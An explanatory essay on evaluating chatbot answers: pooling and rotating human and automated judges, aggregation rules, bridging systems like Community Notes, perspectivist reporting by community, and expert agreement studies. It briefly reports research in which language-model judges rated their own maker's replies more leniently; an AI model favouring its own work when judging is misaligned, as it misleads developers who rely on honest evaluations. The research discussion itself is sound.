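Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. If a Catholic judge says that a chatbot misquoted the Pope, her religion doesn't affect whether it did. Her religion matters only if it would have led her to the same verdict whatever the chatbot had written. A developer can sometimes check this by correcting the quotation and asking her to score the answer again.

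The fifth premise fails for a similar reason. The migrant who worries about the crisis line learned to worry in a particular community, but applying that standard to everyone's chatbot isn't unfair to anyone, because other people can understand the danger once someone points it out. Imposing a community's standard is unfair when its members can't give outsiders a good reason for it. Some verdicts are unfair in this way, but a judge's standpoint doesn't by itself make a verdict unfair.

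The objection also applies to the people who make it, who often learned their suspicion of judges in university departments with strong shared views. Shusterman reports that Smith accepts this about her own theory, claiming no special authority for it and granting that it has to win acceptance like any other. A critic who says only that every judge misses something can consistently add "and so do I." But someone who says that verdicts express nothing except a group's interests has a bigger problem. If that were true, the losing community couldn't complain that a verdict was unfair, because there would be no standard that both sides ought to respect.

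### A blunt answer and a softened one

Suppose a man about to sign the lease on a café asks two chatbots about his business plan. One replies, "This won't work. The rent is more than half of your expected sales." The other praises his energy and the location, then adds that he "may want to look again at how the rent compares with sales". Two judges score the answers. Ruth, whose community expects friends to give bad news plainly, gives the softened answer a 2 out of 5 for being evasive. Paul gives the blunt answer a 2 for being rude, because people in his community hint at bad news so that nobody loses face.

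Training could remove much of this disagreement. Ruth may not realise that "you may want to look again" clearly means no where Paul lives, and Paul may hear contempt where a speaker from Ruth's community would intend none. Each can learn how the other's community speaks. They may also be scoring different things, so a rubric could score clarity and respect separately. Finally, they may predict different reactions to the answers, which the developer could test by showing both answers to people in each community and asking whether they would sign the lease. If half of Ruth's neighbours would sign after reading the softened answer, Paul should admit that it fails them.

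Even if everyone in both communities understands both answers, Ruth may still think that a man risking his savings deserves to hear the plain truth, while Paul may think he deserves not to be humiliated. Hume says that some people prefer a concise style and others a rich one because of their temperament, and that no standard can settle the difference. But he also thinks a critic is wrong to condemn every style but one. By that advice, Ruth and Paul should each give the other's preferred answer a decent mark when it suits the man who asked. However, the chatbot may not know which community he comes from. And if Ruth thinks that softening bad news is dishonest, she'll say that the disagreement isn't about style.

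A trainer could still make the scores match by telling both judges that directness is always better, but the people in Paul's community would find the blunt answer as rude as before.

Even if Paul is right, a developer who sees only his score of 2 can't tell whether the answer was insulting or whether Paul comes from a place where plain speech counts as an insult. Asking him to score it again won't help, because he'll probably give it another 2. The developer needs other evidence, such as Paul's reasons, his score for a reworded answer, or a verdict from Ruth.

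## The case for pooling and rotating judges

A developer who doubts Paul's score for the blunt answer can also ask Ruth and ten more people. Supporters of pooling and rotation want to make this routine and change the judges regularly, so that nobody judges alone or for too long. Whether the judges correct one another's errors depends on how alike they are, how the developer combines their verdicts, and who chose them.

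### What averaging removes

Suppose an answer deserves a certain score, and each judge misses it by an error that varies from answer to answer with variance s². If the judges err independently, the average of n judges has an error variance of s²/n, so a big enough panel gets as close to the right score as anyone could want. But judges with similar training tend to miss the same things. If the errors of any two judges correlate at r, the result is:

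variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The variance of the sum of the n errors contains s² once for each judge and rs² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives the formula.

With s = 1 and r = 0.3, a single judge has a variance of 1, a panel of three has 0.53 and a panel of ten has 0.37. No such panel can get below 0.3, because the first term in the brackets doesn't shrink as the panel grows. It is therefore better to look for judges who differ from one another before looking for more judges. Three judges with independent errors have a variance of 0.33, which is lower than that of the ten similar judges, and four have 0.25, which is lower than any number of similar judges can reach.

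The same result gives an "effective" number of judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which is the number of independent judges who would be as precise as the n judges together. With r = 0.3, ten judges are as precise as 2.7 independent ones.

The formula covers only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If everyone on a panel scores a reply one point too high for naming a psychiatrist first, the average is one point too high however many judges there are. Opposite biases cancel only if the panel has the right number of judges with each. Suppose judges from Ruth's community overrate blunt answers by a point and judges from Paul's underrate them by a point. A panel with two judges from each community is correct on average, while a panel with three from Ruth's and one from Paul's is half a point too high.

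All of this assumes that there is a right score. When judges differ in their standards, as Ruth and Paul do, the mean of their scores is only a compromise, and it changes with who is on the panel. A developer may still want a compromise, but has to defend the choice of judges as fair, since nobody can show that the resulting score is accurate.

### How alike automated judges are

Measuring r requires knowing when a judge is wrong. That is hard to establish for qualities like tact, so there are few good figures for them. Automated judges are easier to study when they work on questions with an accepted answer.

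Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven makers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If they had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and were wrong on 9% of those.

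Choosing models from different makers didn't help much, since the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. Human annotators did better, with ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This is a rough estimate that comes from resampling the combined answers and doesn't track individual annotators.

Better models may be more alike in their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On average each was right on 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five smaller, less accurate ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for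 the three strong models alone. The formula for the effective number assumes that all judges have errors of the same size, which these did not. On a second dataset, about safety, the strong models had much less of an advantage, and the mixed panel beat the three by 71.3% to 68.0%. Judges that differ from those already on a panel are worth adding if they are roughly as good.

Automated judges also differ in severity. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how 24 models behave under pressure, for example when a user with a hopeless business plan claims expert backing and asks for help polishing it. Three judges scored about 450 of the transcripts from 1 to 5. They ranked the answers similarly, with Gemini 3 Pro's scores correlating with Claude Opus 4.5's at 0.72 and GPT-5.2's at 0.77. But GPT-5.2 scored lower overall, averaging 3.43, compared with 4.06 for Claude and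 4.15 for Gemini. The 0.63 gap between GPT and Claude is larger than the 0.55 gap between the models ranked sixth and eighteenth in the study.

A model used as a judge might favour its own maker's models, but Petrova and Burden found almost no sign of this in Claude. The Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the rest, and the GPT and Gemini judges gave them similar leads (0.39 and 0.35).

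Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found another reason to worry about relying on a single judge. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models noticed that something was missing or answered confidently anyway. Judges from the same four makers then scored every reply. GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own replies appropriate, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated 78% of them appropriate, Grok 4.3 67% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 64%. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, and third when each model was scored only by the other makers' judges.

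Part of that drop occurred because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After adjustment for this leniency, its apparent advantage from judging itself was about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance because there were so few conversations. When all four judges scored every model, removing any one judge did not change the ranking. Pooling therefore mostly fixed the problem, which came from letting a model be the only judge of its own work.

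Pooling couldn't correct for leniency that the judges shared. Two independent clinicians scored 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the automated judges had scored them. The stricter clinician found 52% appropriate, while the four judges' approval rates ranged from 66 to 84%. This clinician also rejected about one in four of the replies that all four judges approved. But the other clinician approved 70%, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that. How much bias the judges shared therefore depends on which clinician was right.

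### Same scores, different winners

A developer with a panel still has to choose a rule for combining its verdicts, and the rule can decide the result. Suppose that seven judges, four from Ruth's community and three from Paul's, score two answers to the café owner. One is the blunt answer. The other praises his energy at some length, then tells him plainly that the rent is too high. (The scores are invented.)

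| | Ruth's community | Paul's community | Mean | Mean without highest and lowest | Judges who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 3.71 | 3.80 | 4 |
| Praise, then plain news | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 3.86 | 3.80 | 3 |

The second answer has the higher mean score, but the blunt one wins a majority vote. The two tie on the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores.

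The mean reflects how strongly each judge feels, so judges who give the most extreme scores have the most influence. This led to a dispute in ice dancing at the 2026 Winter Olympics. A French judge scored the French couple nearly eight points above the Americans in the free dance, and according to Associated Press' *ISU defends Olympic ice dance scoring after French judge’s margin swings gold* (2026), the Americans would have won gold without her scores. Five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead in that dance and three others had the French couple narrowly ahead, as CBS Sports' *2026 Winter Olympics* (2026) reports. Her strong preference therefore outweighed the milder preference of the majority. The International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, defended the result and called a range of scores normal. A big margin isn't proof of bias, and the judge may have sincerely thought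 the French couple danced much better.

Trimming reduces this kind of influence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose five judges would honestly score an answer 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 out of 10. If one of the judges who thinks it deserves a 6 gives it a 10 instead, the plain mean rises from 6.2 to 7.0. The trimmed mean still rises from 6.33 to 6.67, because her 10 is dropped in place of a 7, which now counts. Trimming also discards honest outliers. The one judge who thinks of the migrant afraid to ring a crisis line will often give the lowest score on the panel, and that score is dropped.

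Under majority vote, no judge gains by exaggerating. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Kohli's results show how much this depends on independence. If most judges share a mistaken view on some question, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more certain.

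Voting also ignores how strongly each judge holds an opinion and discards the minority's views. People can game it by packing the panel or trading votes. After the pairs skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics, investigators looked into claims of vote-swapping, and the skating union suspended a French judge for misconduct. The Canadian pair, who had come second, were given gold medals alongside the original winners.

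Choosing how many votes a reply needs to pass is also a choice about how strict the panel should be. When Afrasyab counted a two-two split as approval, the panel passed 16 replies that the stricter clinician had rejected. Requiring all four votes cut this to 8, but it raised the number of replies that the panel failed and the clinician had accepted from 1 to 3.

When judges discuss a case until they all agree, they can change their minds after a colleague points out something they missed, such as the migrant's fear of the crisis line. Combining their scores by arithmetic doesn't allow this. But people also give way for worse reasons. *Judging the Judges* (2018) cites research in which gymnastics judges who could see their colleagues' marks moved their own towards them. A confident or senior judge can sway the others in this way, so a verdict that five people agreed on may reflect the judgement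 of only one. Organisers can limit this influence by recording each judge's score before the discussion and keeping it afterwards.

### Bridging

Another rule is to look for verdicts endorsed by people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. A note that many raters like can stay hidden if those raters all come from one side.

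As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, the core of the system predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers the viewpoints solely from which notes people rated alike, by choosing the values that best fit all the ratings. Support that a note's viewpoint can explain doesn't count towards its quality.

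In a simplified example, the overall average is 0.5 and each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. On one note, 90 raters with viewpoint +1 all give a 1 and 10 raters with viewpoint −1 all give a 0. A note viewpoint of 0.5 and a quality of 0 fit these ratings perfectly (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so the note gets no credit for its 90% approval. A second note, approved by only 70% of raters on each side, has a viewpoint of 0 and a higher quality of 0.2. X typically publishes a note only if its quality is above 0.40, so neither would be published.

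Bridging would suit some of the disagreement between Ruth and Paul. If each community has equal weight, the answer that praises first and then gives the plain news averages 4, while the blunt answer averages 3.5. Neither side finds the first answer terrible.

But bridging often gives no verdict. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used, the system had rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, leaving 88.1% undecided. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) similarly found that raters reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes, and points out that some notes never get enough ratings. Other notes divide people. In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), notes about scams bridged easily, while notes about elections and Gaza bridged poorly. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that the method may neglect contentious claims that could be checked. A developer who used bridging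 to judge chatbots would probably get clear verdicts on answers about fraud but very few on answers about abortion, where the fairness of the judges matters most.

A coordinated group can game bridging by building up rating histories that make its accounts look politically diverse, then having them all endorse the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, calculated that fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of the lower-quality notes over the threshold. They have since added defences. A group can also block notes. In the simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters suppressed all the helpful notes of one leaning, without affecting other notes, once they made up about 20% of raters.

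A closed panel is safer in this respect, because its organisers know who the judges are and can decide which answers each one rates, whereas Community Notes lets people choose what to rate. The panel's small size is the bigger obstacle. Community Notes estimates a rater's viewpoint from many ratings that overlap with other people's, and three clinicians can't supply enough of them, so the organisers would have to decide in advance which communities count as opposed.

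### Who appoints the panel

Judged sports have pooled judges' scores for longer than anyone in AI, and their judges' loyalties are easy to guess. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) found that judges favoured their own country's athletes in aerobic, artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but not in acrobatics or trampoline. For some judges, this bias was two to three times as large as an average judge's total error. Yet in artistic gymnastics, national bias changed who stood on the podium in only one final. The panels limited the effect of some very partisan judges, which is good evidence for pooling when biases point in different directions.

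The economist Eric Zitzewitz found national bias in both ski jumping and figure skating. In Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, he writes that ski jumping judges undo one another's biases, while figure skating judges reinforce them. Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014) reports his finding that, for events like the Olympics, the international ski federation picked the least biased judges, while figure skating let national federations choose, and they picked the most biased. A panel of one judge from each AI company, chosen by the companies, would look balanced but have the same weakness.

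After the vote-trading scandals, the skating union began hiding which judge had given which mark, so that judges who made a deal couldn't check whether the others had kept it. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from spotting favouritism. Zitzewitz found in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country grew slightly after the reforms, and elsewhere he put the increase in bias at about 20%. This is a reason to publish each judge's scores along with the pooled score, if necessary under a code name that stays the same from round to round.

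### Why rotate judges

Rotation serves three purposes, and they call for different arrangements.

The first reason to pool and rotate judges is to separate a judge's severity from a model's quality. Suppose two models both deserve 3.5. A lenient judge, who scores everything half a point high, scores only Model 1, and a strict judge, who scores everything half a point low, scores only Model 2. Model 1 gets 4.0 and Model 2 gets 3.0, even though they are equally good. If both judges score both models, which is called crossed assignment, each model averages 3.5. When there are too many answers for every judge to read, the judges' workloads only need to overlap, because an analyst can then estimate each judge's severity and remove it from the scores. Community Notes makes the same correction with a term for each rater's leniency.

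Excluding judges from scoring their own maker's models can bring back the problem of uneven strictness. When Afrasyab did this, a different set of three judges scored each model, and some sets were stricter than others, so the study uses the resulting ranking only as a check on the main one. It is safer to have every judge score every model and then test whether judges favour their own maker's models.

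Crossed assignment removes only constant severity, meaning strictness that a judge applies equally to every answer. If Paul is strict about blunt answers and generous about tactful ones, he will mark a blunt model down under any schedule.

The second purpose is to prevent familiarity and capture. A clinician who has read five thousand replies that end with an offer to keep talking may stop noticing the offer. If the developer pays her every month, she may also start to avoid verdicts that would lose her the work. When a developer trains models on the same small panel's scores, the models can pick up those judges' personal tastes. Judges therefore need fixed terms, followed by a period when they can't return.

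Financial auditing has rotation rules because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. EU law generally requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. US law requires a change of lead partner every five years but lets the firm stay. Whether changing firms improves audits remains disputed, because a new firm brings a fresh perspective but knows much less about the business. AI developers could copy the US compromise by replacing the head of a panel and keeping some of its members.

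The third purpose is to limit fatigue and distress. Red teamers may spend their days coaxing a model into describing abuse or encouraging suicide. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares their work to content moderation, in which people review harmful material for online platforms, and argues that companies should protect red teamers' well-being as well as their expertise. Moving people to milder tasks every few weeks would shorten each person's exposure, but it would also expose more people, so it can't replace psychological support or a right to refuse.

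### What rotation costs

Judges who leave take their experience with them. In *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) found that when members of the public judged whether statements were true, the quality of their judgements improved over time. If a clinician leaves just after learning to spot early signs of a delusion in a transcript, the panel loses a valuable judge and has to calibrate her replacement.

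Rotation also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Say a model scores 4.0 in spring, and its successor scores 3.6 in autumn from a new panel. The successor may be worse or the panel may be stricter. To find out, the developer can have the new panel score a sample of the spring answers. If those answers now get 3.7, the panel accounts for 0.3 of the drop and the model for 0.1. Replacing a third of the judges at a time helps too, because those who stay have scored both models.

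No trial of rotation in AI red-teaming appears to have been published, so the case for it there rests on these arguments and on experience in other fields. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by the participants' role and expertise, by how many took part, and by whether they worked alone or in teams. A trial would be fairly simple to run. A developer could give two similar teams the same model for three months, replace a third of one team each month, and count how many different failures each team found. Outside judges who didn't know which team had reported each failure would also need to rate how serious it was.

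## The case for reporting each community's verdict separately

A developer who pools and rotates judges still gets one score, and some people think a single score leaves out the information the developer most needs. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users share Ruth's standard and 30% share Paul's. The old version scores 3.5 in both communities. The new version is blunter and scores 4.5 in Ruth's community but 2.5 in Paul's. The average across users rises from 3.5 to 3.9 (0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2.5), so the developer releases the new version as an improvement, even though it is worse for 30% of users.

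Machine-learning researchers call the alternative perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues proposed it in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) for the data that people label to train and test AI models. Researchers usually keep only the label that most people chose. Under weak perspectivism, they collect labels from many different people and then combine them, as a pooled panel does. Under strong perspectivism, the only version that is an alternative to pooling, they keep every label and use them all in training and testing.

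Basile and colleagues would extend the idea to fields that most people consider objective. When pathologists graded ovarian tumours, for example, their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. But a tumour behaves the same way whatever grade it is given, so some of those pathologists were probably wrong. The paper lists separating error from legitimate difference as an unsolved problem.

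Researchers also make the opposite mistake of treating a difference as an error. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that "bias" has two meanings. A judge whose scores are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If she belongs to the community that a comment insults and understands it better than the other judges, the average score may be the prejudiced one.

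### How larger panels silence a minority

Suppose the developer draws judges at random from the same users and takes a majority vote. Paul's standard wins on a panel of five only if at least three members hold it, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Judges on the panel | Chance that at least one holds the minority standard | Chance that the minority standard wins |
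|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 11 | 98% | 8% |
| 25 | over 99% | 2% |

A larger panel is more likely to include someone like Paul but less likely to reach his verdict. Adding judges helps when they are all looking for the same right answer, but here it only makes the larger community more certain to win. That is fine if the developer wants to know what most users prefer, but it is a problem if the developer then describes the result as the verdict of "users", because the same 30% will lose nearly every time the two standards conflict.

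Automated judges can also lose the minority's standard, because developers choose them by checking how well they match people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes one such check. In its simulations, an automated judge that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool of annotators. The test is designed to detect what the annotators have in common, and the paper recommends variants for researchers who want to represent each perspective.

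### Scores broken down by group

The simplest remedy is to record which groups the judges belong to and publish a score for each group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this with 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Participants chatted with two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models overall. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

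The participants were ordinary users who chose their own topics, so the young and the old may have been judging different kinds of conversation. They also declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary chats may seldom test these qualities, so a developer who wants each community's verdict on them would have to choose the conversations.

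*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports scores from representatives of five African communities who judged AI-generated stories. Scores from five automated judges correlated strongly with those of the Luo representatives (0.82 to 0.89) but only weakly with those of the AmaXhosa representatives (0.26 to 0.40). The Luo representatives agreed with one another about as well as the AmaXhosa representatives did, so careless human scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation wouldn't know that the automated judges were unreliable for one community.

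Scoring each quality separately also helps. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural safety benchmark, scores safety and cultural appropriateness separately for each locale because it found that models fail at the two at different rates and on different prompts. Two communities might agree that an answer is safe and disagree only about whether it is polite.

### Choosing a jury

Publishing scores by group leaves readers to decide whose verdict matters. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that makes its user state this in advance. It is meant for any task on which people disagree, but they demonstrated it on the moderation of online comments, using data in which 17,280 people had rated comments for toxicity from 0 to 4 and had described themselves by gender, race, politics and other traits. It works in four steps:

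1. The user fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, or with four seats reserved for whichever group a comment is about.
2. The system randomly picks people from the data who fit each seat.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment. Like software that recommends films, it learns from the content, from the person's groups and from the person's own past ratings.
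4. The system combines the predictions into a verdict, repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's verdict, along with how often other juries would have disagreed.

The user can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. If replacing one juror is enough, the verdict depended on the choice of jury.

The predictions missed people's real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The average error fell further for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. When 16 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 13.6% of the decisions differed from the standard model's. Some of these changes may have come from the new software, because Gordon and colleagues didn't compare the moderators' juries with a jury drawn in the data's original proportions.

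Algorithms predict the votes of these juries, which makes them cheap to run but less trustworthy. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of algorithm that predict individual raters. The algorithms generally did better on people who tend to agree with others, but not significantly better on people who had supplied more ratings. Predicted juries may therefore be least accurate about dissenters, whom the method is supposed to include.

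Newer versions use large language models. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants had to predict each person's own labels. One entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that a language model could do this effectively after seeing examples of labelled texts. A simpler method is to give the model only a demographic description. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) used this method to have three models rate the safety of prompts. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training models on people's gender, age, race and education did little to improve predictions of their ratings, while training on their own past ratings helped much more. Developers would therefore do better to ask members of a demographic group for their ratings than to have a model answer as one of them.

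### Declaring the standard first

Another approach is to label each score with the judge's standard. Jafari and colleagues suggested this after finding that their psychiatrists disagreed because they had different views of good care. Judges would state their standard before scoring, and the developer would publish each score with its judge's statement. OpenAI's reply to the frightened user might get "2, from a judge who requires a reminder that the chatbot is an AI" and "4, from a judge who requires only a referral to professional help". Readers could find the score based on the standard they share without knowing the judge's country or religion.

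A declaration would also help with the problem Basile and colleagues left open. If the first judge gives top marks for boundaries to a reply with no reminder, she has made a mistake by her own standard. If she gives it a 2, as she said she would, nobody can dismiss the score as carelessness.

Jafari and colleagues haven't tested the method, and judges may not be able to put their whole standard into words. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. The study used language models to describe each rater's values from examples of that person's ratings. These descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and were more informative than demographics. But they were based on ratings that people had already given, and a judge's own advance declaration could be vaguer or more flattering. A developer could test a declaration by checking how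 well a colleague can use it to predict the judge's scores.

### Who draws the boundaries?

Paul belongs to a country, a religion, an age group and a profession, and his dislike of blunt answers could come from any of them. Before publishing his community's verdict, someone has to decide which community that is. That person can hide a disagreement by merging two groups, or make a small faction look important by reporting it separately. The traits that are easy to record may also be poor predictors of people's judgments. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which race helped predict how people would label comments, but gender and education didn't. People's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content helped a great deal.

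A pooled score has a boundary too, since someone decided whom to include, but pointing this out doesn't help anyone draw better boundaries. A supporter of separate reporting can more usefully propose grouping judges by their standards. In *Value Profiles*, grouping raters by their values explained more of their disagreement than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits. However, if a developer sorts judges by how they scored some answers, the groups are bound to differ on those answers. The groups are meaningful only if they also differ on answers that weren't used to sort them.

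Developers can also publish each judge's scores, as Basile and colleagues recommend, so that critics can regroup the scores. This limits the power of whoever first drew the boundaries between communities. But it also puts the judges' privacy at risk, because someone with an unusual combination of traits may be easy to identify even without a name.

### Divided groups and small ones

Even a well-drawn group may not have a single verdict. The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as if it described each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding people's demographic groups to a model of how they rate toxic comments didn't significantly improve its predictions. In *Jury Learning*, the average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with knowledge of people's groups alone, and to 0.61 with knowledge of who they were as well, so groups alone provided less than a third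 of the improvement. In the study of African stories, agreement among the Xichangana representatives was poor (an ICC of 0.33), so their average score is a weak guide to what any one of them thought.

This is a good reason to publish the spread of scores within each group, but differences between groups still matter. Suppose 60% of one community and 40% of another find an answer insulting. A person's community is a poor guide to their reaction, but if each community has a million users, the answer insults 200,000 more people in the first.

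Averages from small groups of judges are imprecise. If judges within a community typically differ from its average by one point, the average of three judges has a standard error of 0.58 and could be a full point off. Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by several traits. The test data for *Jury Learning* included 11,262 people but only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 22 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 68% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists.

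Petrova and colleagues handle this with partial pooling, in which each group borrows information from the rest. In its simplest form:

group estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = t² ÷ (t² + s²/n)

Here t is how much communities really differ, s is how much judges within a community differ, and n is the number of judges from that community. Suppose t is 0.5, s is 1, the overall average is 4 and the average from judges in Paul's community is 2. With three judges, w is 0.43 and the estimate is 3.1. With thirty, w is 0.88 and the estimate is 2.2.

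Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it moves a small community's score towards everyone else's, which separate reporting is meant to prevent. It is better to recruit disproportionately many judges from small communities. Petrova and colleagues did this, collecting roughly similar numbers of comparisons from each of their 22 groups. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such recruitment can burden minorities, especially if they get no better service in return.

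### Standards that deserve no weight

If one community's judges give top marks to a chatbot that tells a woman to go back to her violent husband, developers can publish that verdict without acting on it. They may also learn what users there will hear from their neighbours. But to train a model on communities' verdicts, developers have to decide which ones to exclude. Gordon and colleagues accept that choosing racist jurors will produce a racist classifier.

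Perspectivism alone doesn't provide a reason to exclude anyone. Fleisig and colleagues complain that most work in the field doesn't state the limits of acceptable disagreement, and they want researchers to set them openly in advance. Their example is a painting of a bird, which people can reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". A developer might announce that it will ignore any standard based on a factual mistake or on approval of serious violence. Communities would argue about these limits, but they could at least see what the rule was. Someone would still have to defend the rule on moral grounds.

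### What can stay plural

Evaluators can publish a separate verdict for each community, and readers can choose among them. But the developer has to either release the model or not, and in any single reply the chatbot has to either remind the frightened user that it is an AI or leave the reminder out.

Giving every community a veto would be too strict. If ten communities each independently approve nine models in ten, only about 35% of models will be approved by all ten. Using the average score would bring back the problem with Paul's community. A developer could compromise by requiring a minimum score from every community on serious harms, such as encouraging suicide, and using the average for matters of style. The developer would then need to decide which failures count as serious, and communities may disagree about that too.

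Some conflicts disappear when developers look for a better answer. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one person wants a concise reply and another wants one that doesn't discriminate, and a single reply can do both. The answer that praises the café owner's energy and then tells him plainly about the rent is a similar compromise. Developers can also adapt a model to its users, but this has limits, because the frightened user might give his highest score to a reply that agrees with him about the planes.

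Knowing where a model will be used makes the choice easier. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the makers of a crisis hotline tool could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits callers in crisis. A general-purpose chatbot may get messages from people in danger and from people idly curious about coping strategies, so no single approach suits all its users. Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review for the replies that divide the experts most, but clinicians may disagree about what caution requires. Ending a conversation with a referral protects some users from relying on a chatbot, but it can cut off someone who has no other support.

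Gordon and colleagues worry that companies will use juries to avoid blame for their decisions, and insist that whoever deploys a system remains responsible for it. Separate verdicts could become a similar excuse if a developer published them and released the model anyway. To prevent this, the developer could publish its decision rule before the judging starts, and afterwards name the communities whose verdicts it overruled and explain why.

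## Whether trained experts agree when they share a rubric

Publishing a separate verdict for every community is expensive, and much of that money would be wasted if trained experts agreed once they shared a rubric. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do. In one, three psychiatrists barely agreed about how well chatbots answered people in distress. In the other, pairs of experts recruited by the company Forum AI agreed fairly well about how chatbots handled news and politics.

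### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, nine for each of ten risks, such as encouraging suicide, going along with a delusion or punishing the habits of someone with ADHD. The nine messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user mentions only an increasingly elaborate after-work routine in the guarded version, but says in the blunt version that they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

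The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and comparing practice scores. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, working alone and without knowing which model had written each reply. The ICC for a single judge ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, so agreement was poor on every factor. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero on four of the eight.

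The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about ADHD, although clinicians have clearer safety rules for suicide. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by how far the three scores for a reply lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for replies about suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have one of 0.67, so the difference between topics is modest. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about hallucinations (0.602) than about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD had a p-value of 0.022, which is weak evidence because the pair was picked from near the two ends of a list of ten topics ranked by disagreement.

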